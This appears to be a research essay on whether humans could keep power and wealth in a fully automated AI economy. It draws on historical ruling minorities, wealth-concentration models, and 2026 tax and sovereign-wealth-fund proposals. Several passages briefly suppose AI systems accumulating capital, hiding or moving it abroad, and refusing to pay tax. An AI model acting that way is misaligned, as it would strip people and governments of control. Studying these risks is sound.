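Voters could find it hard to judge when to act. In Korinek and Suh's models, wages may rise for years before they collapse, so voters might feel safest shortly before they lose their bargaining power. Waiting for clear signs of political decline is also risky. Von Knebel cites research that found that democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid breakdown only about a fifth of the time.

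Laws passed early also have to last. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own or do, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting around it, and countries that keep the limits could end up poorer and weaker than those that don't. International agreement would help, if governments could check that others were complying.

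Institutions can also survive in form after the conditions that gave them power are gone. Britain still has a king centuries after kings stopped governing, and a parliament could go on meeting after its votes had stopped deciding much. Voters who wanted to keep real power would have to secure something a future government would find hard to override. For example, they could require that humans fill enough posts in the army, police and electricity network that a mass refusal would bring the state to a halt. This would raise costs and slow decisions every year, even if the country went a century without needing the protection.

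## Have owners who were few and did little work kept power before?

Britain's landowners kept their titles, their seats in the House of Lords and much of their money long after they stopped governing. Millidge treats them as a warning to humans who expect to live off their capital in an AI economy. Three other groups have also owned wealth far out of proportion to their numbers or their work: the citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates today, the slave-owners of Saint-Domingue (the French colony that became Haiti), and white South Africans. None of them closely matches Hanson's retirees, but they show what has happened to ownership when control was lost, and to control when ownership was lost.

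### The British landed aristocracy

In the early 1870s, radical politicians claimed that only 30,000 people owned land in Britain. The government ordered a count, and its officials found nearly a million owners, most of whom had less than an acre. John Bateman, a Tory, then removed duplicate entries from the official return. Preston History reproduces his summary for England and Wales, which leaves out London.

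| Owners | Number | Million acres | Share of the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers and peeresses | 400 | 5.7 | 17 per cent |
| Other great landowners | 1,288 | 8.5 | 25 per cent |
| Squires | 2,529 | 4.3 | 13 per cent |
| Yeomen and small proprietors | 251,046 | 12.9 | 37 per cent |
| Cottagers with less than an acre | 703,289 | 0.15 | 0.4 per cent |

Public bodies and waste land make up the rest. About 1,700 people therefore owned 41 per cent of the land, and together with the squires, about 4,200 people owned 54 per cent. Ownership was even more concentrated in Scotland, where 1,758 men owned 93 per cent of the land, according to First Things' *Aristocrats at Bay*. In the United Kingdom as a whole, 7,000 people out of 32 million owned over 80 per cent, according to the historian Eric Evans. Britain also had railways, factories and foreign bonds by then, so the landowners' share of all capital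 was smaller than their share of land.

Tenants and labourers did the farming for British landowners. According to *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), a study of what hereditary peers left when they died, the average peer inherited enough never to have to work. But the landowners did a great deal of governing. In 1880, 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons came from the nobility or gentry, according to a New York Review of Books review of *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* by the historian David Cannadine. The House of Lords could block whatever the Commons passed. Younger sons became officers, clergymen, judges and civil servants. Lawrence Stone, reviewing the same book in the London Review of Books, calls the fit between wealth, power and status at the start of the period it covers "near perfect".

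Britain's landed families lost control within about forty years. David Lloyd George's 1909 budget included a supertax and several taxes on land. The Lords rejected it, and he asked why the elected chamber should give way to peers he called "ordinary men chosen accidentally from among the unemployed". The Parliament Act of 1911 took away the Lords' veto over taxes and spending, and let them do little more than delay most other laws. In the same few years, the Home Office and the Treasury stopped filling posts through aristocratic connections. Between the two world wars, barely a tenth of MPs came from landed families.

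British peers kept their wealth for longer. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton use the official valuations of about 3,000 peers' estates at death. They adjust the valuations for prices to see whether peers became poorer, and separately for national income per head to see whether peers fell behind. By both measures, the decline began only after the First World War, and peers fell behind much more than they became poorer. In every decade, the typical peer was still a millionaire in today's money. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* dates the serious decline later, to the Second World War, and finds that rich businessmen with new peerages had masked the losses of older families between the wars.

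### Grain, taxes and votes

Caplan assumes that ownership brings control, and Cannadine's history seems to support him. In *Babbled of green fields*, Bentley (1990) reads Cannadine as saying that the aristocracy went broke in the last two decades of Queen Victoria's reign and that everything else followed from this. Railways had reached the American prairies, so cheap wheat poured into Britain and land there lost much of its value.

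*The Distributional Consequences of Trade* (Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg, 2024) finds that the price of wheat fell by about 15 per cent relative to meat, dairy and other livestock products between 1846 and 1871, and by another 26 per cent by 1901. Across more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales, property in the places best suited to wheat had lost 24 per cent of its value by 1901 relative to property in the places least suited to it. In the paper's model of the economy, the effect of cheap grain on rents ranges from a 10 per cent fall in wheat country to a 10 per cent rise in grazing country. Cheap grain therefore hurt landowners in wheat-growing areas such as Norfolk but may have helped those with cattle farms in the west, which makes it a poor explanation for the decline of landowners as a class.

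Bond and Morton go further and find no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value around the turn of the century, while peers' measured wealth held steady or grew. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the figures exclude "settled" property, which an heir could use but not freely sell or give away, and families held most of their great estates in that form. The figures show that the rest of peers' wealth survived the fall in land values, but not how much the land itself lost.

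Taxes fit the timing better. The top rate of inheritance tax was 8 per cent in 1894, 20 per cent by 1910 and 40 per cent in 1920, and later reached 80 per cent. Average estates fell by nearly £10 million, in 2018 money, among peers who came into their titles from 1920 onwards. But smaller estates are linked more strongly to a high tax rate at the peer's own death than to a high rate when he inherited. We would expect the opposite if taxes had mainly shrunk fortunes as they passed from father to son. Bond and Morton conclude that many peers moved money into trusts or gave it away early, so part of the recorded fall is money that the tax collector couldn't see.

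The effect of the vote is less clear. The reform of 1867 raised the share of men who could vote from about one in eight to one in three. *The political consequences of franchise extension* (Berlinski and Dewan, 2011) finds that the reform changed how hard parties competed and whom they chose as candidates, but finds no evidence that it increased support for the Liberals. *Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy* (Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle, 2014) finds no causal effect on the aristocracy's political role. Consistent with this, landed families still supplied 60 per cent of MPs in 1880.

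However, Parliament widened the vote again in 1884 and 1918, and studies of the 1867 reform can't show what those later reforms did. Comparing places that gained many voters with places that gained few also misses any effect that reaches everywhere. For example, a party changes politics in every constituency when it writes a national budget to please poorer voters, roughly as Lloyd George did in 1909.

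So the order of events doesn't support Caplan. The Lords lost their veto in 1911. After the war, a Parliament they no longer dominated doubled the top rate of inheritance tax, and peers' recorded wealth then fell. Falling rents may have weakened the landowners earlier, especially the smaller ones, but many of the richest still had their fortunes when they lost control.

### Does the case support Millidge?

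Millidge is right about what became of the aristocracy. Its descendants no longer run the country, but most live comfortably, with better medicine and easier travel than any eighteenth-century duke had. His explanation of how this happened is less convincing.

Landowners were still dominant more than a century after industrialisation began in the 1760s, though he argues that industrialists with new kinds of capital soon overtook them. Bond and Morton cite research finding that titled families pulled further ahead of the middle class during the Industrial Revolution. Some landowners had coal under their fields, and the Dukes of Westminster and Bedford owned large parts of London. Growth made these landowners richer because the economy needed more coal and more city land.

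That first century is also a weak test of dilution, because the economy grew so little by the standards of the em scenario. Britain's economy grew perhaps sixfold between 1760 and the 1870s, which is between two and three doublings. Hanson's economy would grow that much in under three months. Even if half of all new wealth in Britain had gone to newcomers, the original owners would still have had more than half of the total.

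When the aristocrats did fall behind, the whole upper class lost ground to the rest of the population, under governments that most of the population had elected. The richest 1 per cent of Britons owned about 70 per cent of the country's wealth at the start of the twentieth century and less than 20 per cent by the early 1980s. Peers stayed well up among the rich throughout, partly because Bond and Morton's sample includes industrialists who received peerages. This suggests that the old families did not lose their share mainly to new entrepreneurs, whose own share should then have grown. The fortunes of the businessmen who became peers fell faster than those of the old landed families.

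Millidge also expects humans' political power to outlast their economic power. In Britain the political power went first.

### Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates

About nine in ten residents of Qatar and the UAE are foreigners. Qatar has around 350,000 citizens and the UAE a little over a million. Citizens make up less than 1 per cent of workers in private companies in Qatar and around 2 per cent in the UAE, although the UAE fines larger companies that don't hire enough of them. Most citizens with jobs work for the state or for companies it owns.

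Qatar's state investment fund manages roughly $500 billion, or about $1.4 million per citizen. But a citizen can't sell her share, withdraw it or vote on how the fund invests it. The state gives her free schooling and health care, help with housing and a good chance of a government job, on terms it sets and can change.

Some citizens also own businesses only on paper. For decades, both countries required a local partner to hold at least 51 per cent of most companies outside special zones, though they have since relaxed the rule. Many of these majority owners collected a yearly fee and signed a side agreement that left the profits and decisions to the foreigner who had started the business.

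Ruling families control the state in Qatar and the UAE. Qatar's constitution makes the Al Thani family's rule hereditary, and the emir appoints the government. In 2021, citizens elected 30 of the 45 members of the advisory council for the first time, but a referendum in 2024 restored the emir's power to appoint all of them. In the UAE, the hereditary rulers of the seven emirates choose the president from among themselves. Voters selected by the rulers elect half of the federal council, which only advises. In 2011, 133 Emiratis signed a petition asking for an elected parliament with real powers. The authorities arrested several activists, and two years later a court convicted 69 people of plotting against the state. The government also stripped some critics of their citizenship, which ended their claim to everything the state provides.

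So the citizens are privileged but not in charge. If humans in an AI economy lived on generous payments from a government they couldn't remove, they would be in much the same position. Ross and his critics argued over whether oil money itself keeps such governments in power.

In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreign workers outnumber citizens about nine to one and do nearly all the private-sector work, yet they have never come close to taking power. They need a job and a visa to stay, and the police can deport anyone who organises a strike. Most come for a few years and send money home, and they do not all share a language. They earn much more than they would at home, so few want to risk their jobs. Deporting a worker is somewhat like switching off a digital one, but it works only because there is another country to send the worker back to.

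### Saint-Domingue

In 1789, Saint-Domingue had about 30,000 white people, almost as many free people of colour, and between 450,000 and 500,000 slaves. The slaves, nearly nine-tenths of the population, did the field work on plantations that supplied much of Europe's sugar and more than half of the world's coffee. The owners were a minority even among free people, since many whites were clerks, soldiers or artisans with little property. Free people of colour owned perhaps a third of the plantations. Some of the richest planters lived in France and hired managers to run their estates.

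Slave owners in Saint-Domingue kept control by force, through French troops, a militia, and a rural police in which free men of colour hunted runaways. Slaves had outnumbered everyone else for generations but had been unable to overthrow the owners, so their numbers alone don't explain the revolt of 1791.

The owners became more outnumbered because they kept buying workers. In the late 1780s, traders brought in at least 30,000 enslaved Africans a year. A planter who bought another worker kept the extra profit but shared the extra danger with all the other planters. Employers would have the same incentive to copy ems.

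By 1791, the free population had split. The revolution in France had set supporters of the king against supporters of the new assemblies, and white colonists had refused to let free men of colour vote. In 1790 the colonists put down a small armed revolt over voting rights, and the next year they executed its leader, Vincent Ogé. In August 1791, slaves in the northern plain rose together and burned hundreds of plantations within weeks. Many of these slaves had been born in Africa, and some had been soldiers there.

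Spain and Britain then joined the fighting. French officials needed an army, so they offered freedom to slaves who would serve, and abolished slavery in the colony in 1793. France confirmed the abolition the following year. Many planters had invited the British to save their property, but the British left in 1798 after losing thousands of men, mostly to disease. Napoleon sent an army in 1802, but yellow fever and the former slaves destroyed it.

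Haiti became independent on 1 January 1804. Its first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, had most of the remaining French inhabitants killed, and its 1805 constitution barred white people from owning land, with a few exceptions. The owners had lost all their political and economic power.

This case differed from an ordinary revolution because much of the owners' property had been people. Freeing the workers therefore expropriated the owners, whatever happened to the land. Freeing ems would do the same if the law treated them as property.

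In 1825, France sent warships to Haiti and demanded 150 million francs to compensate the former planters and their heirs. France later reduced the sum to 90 million, and Haiti spent decades paying off the debt and the loans it had taken out to meet it. The planters and their heirs recovered some of their losses only because a foreign state with a navy backed their claim.

### White South Africans

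Around 1990, white people made up about 13 per cent of South Africa's population. Laws of 1913 and 1936 had left black South Africans with about 13 per cent of the land and reserved nearly all the rest for whites, who also owned almost all large companies. Unlike the other groups of owners, whites did a substantial part of the work. They held perhaps a fifth of the jobs, including most of the managerial and skilled ones. Only they could vote for the dominant chamber of parliament.

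The government had tried to make the black majority into something like the Gulf's foreign workers. It assigned every black South African to one of ten "homelands", declared four of these independent, and took South African citizenship away from the millions of people assigned to those four. No other country recognised the homelands as states, and the mines, farms and factories couldn't run without the people the government called foreigners. Black workers formed large unions after winning legal recognition in 1979. Strikes, boycotts and unrest in the townships made the country steadily harder to govern, and foreign banks stopped renewing its loans.

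Neither the South African government nor the African National Congress (ANC) could defeat the other. The government still had the army, and the ANC had the support of most of the population. In 1992, 69 per cent of white voters backed negotiations, and in April 1994 the ANC won 63 per cent of the vote in the first election open to everyone.

The settlement protected property. The constitution let the state expropriate land only under a general law and with compensation. The new government could have tried to take more, but it needed white owners' investment, skills and taxes, and it knew that money and skilled people could leave. In 1999, the country's biggest mining company, Anglo American, moved its main stock market listing to London.

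White people kept much of their wealth. A government audit in 2017 found that they owned 72 per cent of the farmland that belonged to individuals. In 2022–23, households headed by white people had nearly five times the average income of those headed by black Africans. But the new majority used the state to redistribute. Around 19 million people now receive social grants, paid for by taxes that fall heavily on the better-off, and companies have sold shares to black investors to meet the government's ownership rules.

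White owners in South Africa have kept their property for more than thirty years without white control of the state, which is longer than many people expected in 1994. Their property isn't guaranteed, though. A constitutional amendment to allow expropriation without compensation failed in 2021, with 204 of the 267 votes it needed, but a law that the president signed in January 2025 allows it in limited circumstances. White voters also have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because the party most of them support joined the government when the ANC lost its majority in 2024.

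### The four cases side by side

The first four rows give each group's position at the date in the heading, and the last two give what happened later.

| | British landowners, 1870s | Citizens of Qatar and the UAE, 2020s | Slave-owners of Saint-Domingue, 1789 | White South Africans, about 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Numbers** | 7,000 people out of 32 million | About 10 per cent | Well under 10 per cent | About 13 per cent |
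| **Work** | Almost no farming, much governing | At most 2 per cent of private jobs, many state jobs | Some management, almost no field work | Perhaps a fifth of jobs, mostly skilled |
| **Ownership** | Over 80 per cent of the land | Large benefits from state wealth, no shares they can sell | Nearly all plantations and slaves | Most land and large companies |
| **Control** | 60 per cent of MPs and a veto in the Lords | Ruling families decide, other citizens advise | Local power, backed by French troops | Parliament, army and police |
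| **Later control** | Mostly gone by the 1920s | No change | Gone by 1804 | Passed to the majority in 1994 |
| **Later ownership** | Smaller share, still rich | No change | Gone, with some compensation from 1825 | Mostly kept |

Ownership did not keep a group in control in any of these cases once its political and military position had failed. British peers were still rich in 1911, and white South Africans still owned most of the economy in 1994. Control of the state did more to protect ownership than the reverse. The Gulf's ruling families, for example, run the state and therefore decide who benefits from its wealth.

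Owners who lost control had very different fates. South Africa's new rulers wanted the owners to stay and invest, and both sides accepted the same courts. Haiti's new rulers had been the owners' property, and had fought a French army that they believed had come to enslave them again. Britain's voters taxed the landowners heavily but never wanted to drive them out, except in Ireland, where tenants bought most of the estates with government loans. Owners kept their property after losing power where the new rulers had something to gain from leaving it alone, and it helped if the owners had given them fewer reasons for revenge.

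A minority's share of the population explains little by itself. Whites in South Africa and citizens in Qatar are similar fractions of their populations, but only the white South Africans had to share power with the majority. One difference is that South Africa's majority was living in its own country, while Qatar's is foreign. The majority's work mattered more, because black South Africans could shut down the mines and the slaves of Saint-Domingue could halt sugar production. It also mattered that the minorities did some of the work of governing. British landowners sat in Parliament and commanded regiments, and Gulf citizens still staff the ministries. In Hanson's scenario, humans would retire from governing as well as from producing, unless they deliberately kept those jobs.

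Four famous cases can't establish a general rule. Historians also tend to remember the minorities who fell dramatically, so other cases might make ownership look stronger.

### Where the comparison breaks down

All of these majorities were human. They wanted land, votes, wages or freedom, which the owners could understand and sometimes offer. South Africa's negotiators could talk for months because both sides thought at about the same speed, while AI systems might think fast enough to experience the equivalent of several human lifetimes between meetings. An AI system might also want nothing that humans could offer, or it might have no wishes of its own and so make no demands on its owners.

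The working populations in these cases also grew slowly. White South Africans fell from about 21 per cent of the population in 1911 to about 13 per cent around 1990, so they had about eighty years to notice their share shrinking. The slave trade into Saint-Domingue was the closest precedent for copying workers. Even at its peak, it added less than a tenth to the enslaved population in a year, while a company could add that many digital workers in an afternoon.

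Developers of AI systems can try to decide what those systems want. Planters tried to terrify slaves into obedience, and Gulf recruiters choose workers partly by nationality, but none of them could design workers or decide what they wanted. If the developers succeed, a huge majority of workers might serve a small minority of owners indefinitely, which no human majority has ever done willingly. If they fail, they may fail in the same way with every copy at once, whereas the rebels of 1791 had to persuade one another plantation by plantation.

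The owners who fared best could also sell their labor. White South Africans had skills that the new government needed, and a bankrupt British peer could become a banker or farm in Kenya. Humans in Hanson's economy would have nothing to sell except their property, so the ems would have less reason to offer them a settlement like South Africa's. They would also have no outside power to enforce their claims, as France did for Haiti's former planters by sending warships.

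## Which humans would hold the power, and could it be spread?

If humans own 90 per cent of all capital, that share might be split equally among them, or a thousand families might own all of it. In the second case, most people would depend on the goodwill of a few owners, and it might matter little to them that the owners were human.

### Who owns the shares now

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, gives the distribution of American households' shares in public companies in 2023. If a hundred Americans held $100 of shares in the same proportions, the richest person would have $54, the next nine about $4.33 each, the next forty 15 cents each, and the poorest fifty 2 cents each. The richest tenth therefore owned 93 per cent of the shares. About 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

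Wealth is also very concentrated worldwide. The World Inequality Report 2026 estimates that the richest tenth of adults own about three-quarters of all personal wealth and the poorer half own about 2 per cent.

Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to do badly as investments in an automated economy, because a house in Kansas City doesn't help anyone build robots and the very rich won't want to live in it. Rising land prices might not help homeowners much either. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of what a buyer pays for is the building and the neighbours.

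### When income follows ownership

Most people now live on wages, which are distributed much more equally than wealth. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares. If all income came from capital, the income figure would rise towards the other two. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

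Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing after that. They take the idea from the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn better returns. He said only wars, wasteful heirs or heavy taxes interrupt this. Trammell and Patel think his argument is wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

They argue that he was wrong about the past because machines needed workers. Suppose the owners of 100 units of machinery earn 8 per cent a year, or 8 units. They build another 100, but there aren't enough workers to run them all, so the return falls to 3 per cent. The owners now earn only 6 units from twice as much machinery, while wages rise because workers are scarcer relative to machines. If the new machines are instead robots that need no workers, the return can stay at 8 per cent and the owners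 earn 16 units. Most research supports this account of the past. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that, in the American economy at least, capital has not been a good substitute for labour.

Two families, the Reeds and the Coles, live in an economy where this correction has stopped working. The Reeds have $100 million and earn 10 per cent a year on it. The Coles have $1 million and earn 6 per cent. If each family also earns $100,000 a year in wages, the Reeds' income is 63 times the Coles'. Without wages, it is 167 times the Coles'. The Reeds reinvest four-fifths of their returns, so their fortune grows by 8 per cent a year. The Coles need $40,000 of their $60,000 in returns to live on, so theirs grows by 2 per cent.

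| | The Reeds' wealth | The Coles' wealth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 million | $1 million | 100 to 1 |
| After 30 years | $1 billion | $1.8 million | 560 to 1 |
| After 60 years | $10.1 billion | $3.3 million | 3,100 to 1 |

If both families earned the same return and saved the same fraction of it, the ratio would stay at 100 to 1. If the Coles saved four-fifths but still earned 6 per cent, it would reach about 600 to 1 after 60 years. If they earned 10 per cent but still saved a third, it would reach about 1,400 to 1. The Coles would get richer, but a family that started with $100,000 would receive $6,000 a year and might have to sell its capital to buy food.

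Wealthy investors could earn higher returns than small savers even if everybody had good AI advice, because small savers can't buy into fast-growing companies that haven't yet listed on a stock exchange. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent in recent data. AI could narrow the gap in returns by making it cheaper to pool small savings or to value private companies, but Trammell and Patel doubt that AI would close the gap.

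Today, heirs often waste large fortunes, and new entrepreneurs overtake old families. After full automation, the entrepreneurs would be AI systems that somebody already owned. A family that spent its capital could never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect more rich people to put their money into trusts that stop their descendants from spending it.

Poor countries would have the same problem as poor families. These countries have been catching up partly by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. If human workers no longer matter, a country's income per person would depend mostly on how much capital it starts with. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

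### What the forecast takes for granted

The arithmetic of the two families is simple, but it describes the real future only if several other things are also true:

- Humans, and not AI systems, go on owning nearly all the capital.
- Someone enforces property claims however large they become.
- The owners, or advisers they can trust, still make sensible decisions about an economy they may not understand.
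- Governments could tax the richest heavily but don't.
- The economy still leaves humans room to live.

Trammell and Patel say openly that they assume weak redistribution, but they give their other assumptions much less attention. Some of these assumptions also fit together badly. A state strong enough to protect a trillion-dollar fortune from AI systems could presumably tax it as well. And if, as Trammell and Patel predict, the most patient savers end up owning nearly everything, those savers might well be AI systems, if the law let them own property.

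Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a similar objection in a comment under the essay. He draws on Millidge's argument about dilution and expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, so the heirs of today's rich would lose out along with everyone else.

Kulveit also disputes Trammell and Patel's suggestion that people in a democracy could keep real power without being needed for production if they could still do enough damage to demand a say. Trammell and Patel mention engineered viruses as an example of how widely such power might spread. Kulveit replies that viruses endanger people much more than they endanger a state run by machines, and that a state would have good reason to get rid of citizens who could release them. This seems right about viruses, but it is a weaker reply to citizens who can shut down a data centre, because that threatens the machines.

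The Reeds' fortune could give them power over the Coles, even though the Coles are three times richer than their grandparents and the Reeds' billions haven't taken anything from them. The Coles might have little to complain about if the Reeds spent the money only on paintings. But the Reeds could also pay for every campaign advertisement in the country or, as Trammell and Ho warn, own self-replicating drones that nobody else could match.

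### Taxes that still raise money

To narrow the gap, a government needs revenue, and governments in rich countries now get most of theirs by taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that such a tax could raise. A higher rate takes more of each hour's pay but also makes people work fewer hours. If s is labour's share of output and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay, the maximum revenue as a share of output is

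s / (1 + εs).

With ε at 0.5, a government could raise up to 46 per cent of output by taxing wages when labour's share is 60 per cent, but only 9.5 per cent when labour's share is 10 per cent. All American taxes total about 25 per cent of output. By this formula, a wage tax couldn't raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29 per cent.

Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxes on consumption, such as value-added tax. They estimate that a single American consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 per cent to replace all other taxes. Such a tax also falls on wealth people have already accumulated. If a woman has saved $1 million and pays a 25 per cent tax on everything she buys, she can buy $800,000 worth of goods, as if the government had taken a fifth of her savings at the start. She gains nothing by spending sooner, so the tax doesn't discourage saving.

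A consumption tax also does little to stop the Reeds pulling ahead. In the first year they spend $2 million out of an income of $10 million, and a 25 per cent tax takes $400,000 of that. If the government shares the revenue equally, most families gain a great deal. But the Reeds still reinvest $8 million, so their fortune grows as fast as before. Trammell and Patel likewise conclude, in a note for economists, that a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone still ends in complete concentration of capital. The tax could therefore pay for a basic income without spreading control.

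Governments could also tax rents, meaning income above what someone must be paid to do something. The standard example is a tax on unimproved land, which doesn't reduce the supply of land. Governments could also tax radio frequencies and monopoly profits. However, a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5 per cent of income. AI companies might earn large monopoly profits, but tax officials would struggle to distinguish these from a fair reward for a risky investment.

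Trammell and Patel prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital itself, agreed between countries. They accept that it would slow growth more in an automated economy than it would today, because growth would then depend directly on how much people save. They would focus especially on taxing large inheritances and use some of the revenue to top up small ones. People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future spending, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital.

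The main difficulty with taxing capital is that its owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her old machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. At a 5 per cent return, it takes nearly a decade for her to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At a 100 per cent return, it takes less than a year. Robot factories also don't need a skilled population nearby, so they could be built almost anywhere. In 2010 the United States pushed Switzerland into giving up bank secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America. Such threats might not work against a tax haven full of robots, because it might soon have a larger economy than the countries threatening it.

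Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what they make, so there is little human consumption left to tax. They compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree, because taking too much now leaves less to take later. In their simplest model, the best tax takes about 4 per cent of the AI systems' capital each year, which is a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. With other plausible assumptions, it is about 11 per cent. The model leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because it assumes the AI systems can't hide their capital, move it abroad or refuse to pay.

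### Cash or capital

A government with revenue can give its citizens cash or capital. In June 2026, Trammell and Ho ranked the main proposals by how much control of the capital each would give people, from least to most.

| Scheme | What citizens receive | How they can influence the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | They can't |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Elect politicians who tax and regulate companies |
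| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from shares that the state owns | Elect politicians who also decide how the state votes its shares |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Vote the shares themselves |
| Universal basic capital with switches | Machines of their own | Direct them, stop them or even destroy them |

The ranking is partly about security, because people who hold only a promise of cash have nothing to fall back on if a government that no longer needs them stops paying.

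Trammell and Ho warn that control has more than one dimension. Suppose ten million citizens own half of a company. If each holds her own shares, she has a twenty-millionth of the votes and little reason to use them. If a state fund holds the same shares for everyone, it can challenge management at the next shareholder meeting. The fund gives citizens more control over the company, as long as they control the fund. But a government that wanted to turn the company against its citizens would need to capture only the fund, whereas individual owners could each refuse to cooperate.

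Citizens could receive company shares with no votes, but these would give them little more than a basic income paid by companies. A small stake with a veto over certain changes might protect them better than a large stake without one.

It isn't obvious that the state should choose capital for people, since anyone who received cash and wanted control could buy voting shares or a family farm. Trammell and Ho give reasons why this might not be enough. People who grew up living on wages might save too little. Individuals may also not consider that their saving protects their neighbours, by helping to keep ownership wide and stop a few people from becoming too powerful. A state fund might also have access to investments that are closed to small savers, which would remove one of the Reeds' advantages.

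If people can sell their capital, some will. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply because they needed money at once. Trammell and Ho note that a scheme could restrict sales. That would keep ownership spread out, though a person who can't sell her shares owns them in a weaker sense.

### Proposals in 2026

The most ambitious American proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. It would tax large AI companies by making them hand over half of their stock to a public fund. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the tax would also apply to new companies once their AI sales reached $200 million a year, and companies with other businesses would have to separate those from their AI business.

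Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year by distributing 5 per cent of its value, or about $350 billion. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the magazine Prospect, so the payments would replace about 3 per cent of wages. To replace all wages by distributing 5 per cent a year, the fund would have to be worth about $240 trillion.

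The bill would give the public much more control than income. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares, and Sanders's office says it would use those votes to block decisions that hurt Americans and push for policies that help them. If every share carried one vote, half of the votes would be enough to block a proposal that needed a majority, but not to pass one. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, so citizens would have a say only through the politicians they elected.

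American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that a government with seats on AI companies' boards would have perverse incentives. An owner of half of every large AI company has less reason to want them to undercut one another. Prospect adds that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would be reluctant to regulate the companies strictly. The tax might also discourage new companies. Korinek and Lockwood note that a one-off tax on existing wealth makes investors worry about another, and under this bill the founder of any growing AI company would know from the start that she might lose half of it.

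Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists one sponsor and no action since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Sanders points to Norway and Alaska as precedents, but their funds give people much less control over companies. Norway's is worth over $2 trillion, according to Prospect. It owns more than 2 per cent of all European shares, but its rules generally limit it to 10 per cent of the votes in any one company. Individual Norwegians can't withdraw their share of the fund. The money helps pay for public services instead, so Trammell and Ho consider the arrangement closer to "universal basic services", in which the state meets people's needs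 directly.

Alaska's fund, which the *Bill Summary* values at over $89 billion, paid each resident $1,000 in cash in 2025. Alaska has about 740,000 people, so each resident's share of the fund was about $120,000, and the payment was less than 1 per cent of that.

OpenAI made its own proposal for a public wealth fund in April 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested giving such a fund 5 per cent of the company, and has said that Anthropic, Meta and Google should do the same. The public would receive 5 per cent of any dividends, but the other shareholders could outvote it nineteen to one. Prospect suspects that Altman would consider 5 per cent a bargain if it protected OpenAI from regulation. Both his plan and Sanders's count as sovereign wealth funds in Trammell and Ho's ranking, although Sanders's would give the public a stake ten times as large.

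President Trump has also shown interest in a sovereign wealth fund. He ordered officials to plan one in February 2025, but none existed by June 2026, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). His advisers disagree about what to do with any AI shares the government acquires. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a state fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children.

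Bessent's idea is the closest of these to universal basic capital, because each child would own something that the state didn't hold for her. But she might still have no vote, because the law that created the accounts requires the money to be invested in index funds, whose managers vote the shares. Unless Congress changed that rule, a few fund managers would have the say that Trammell and Ho's ranking attributes to citizens.
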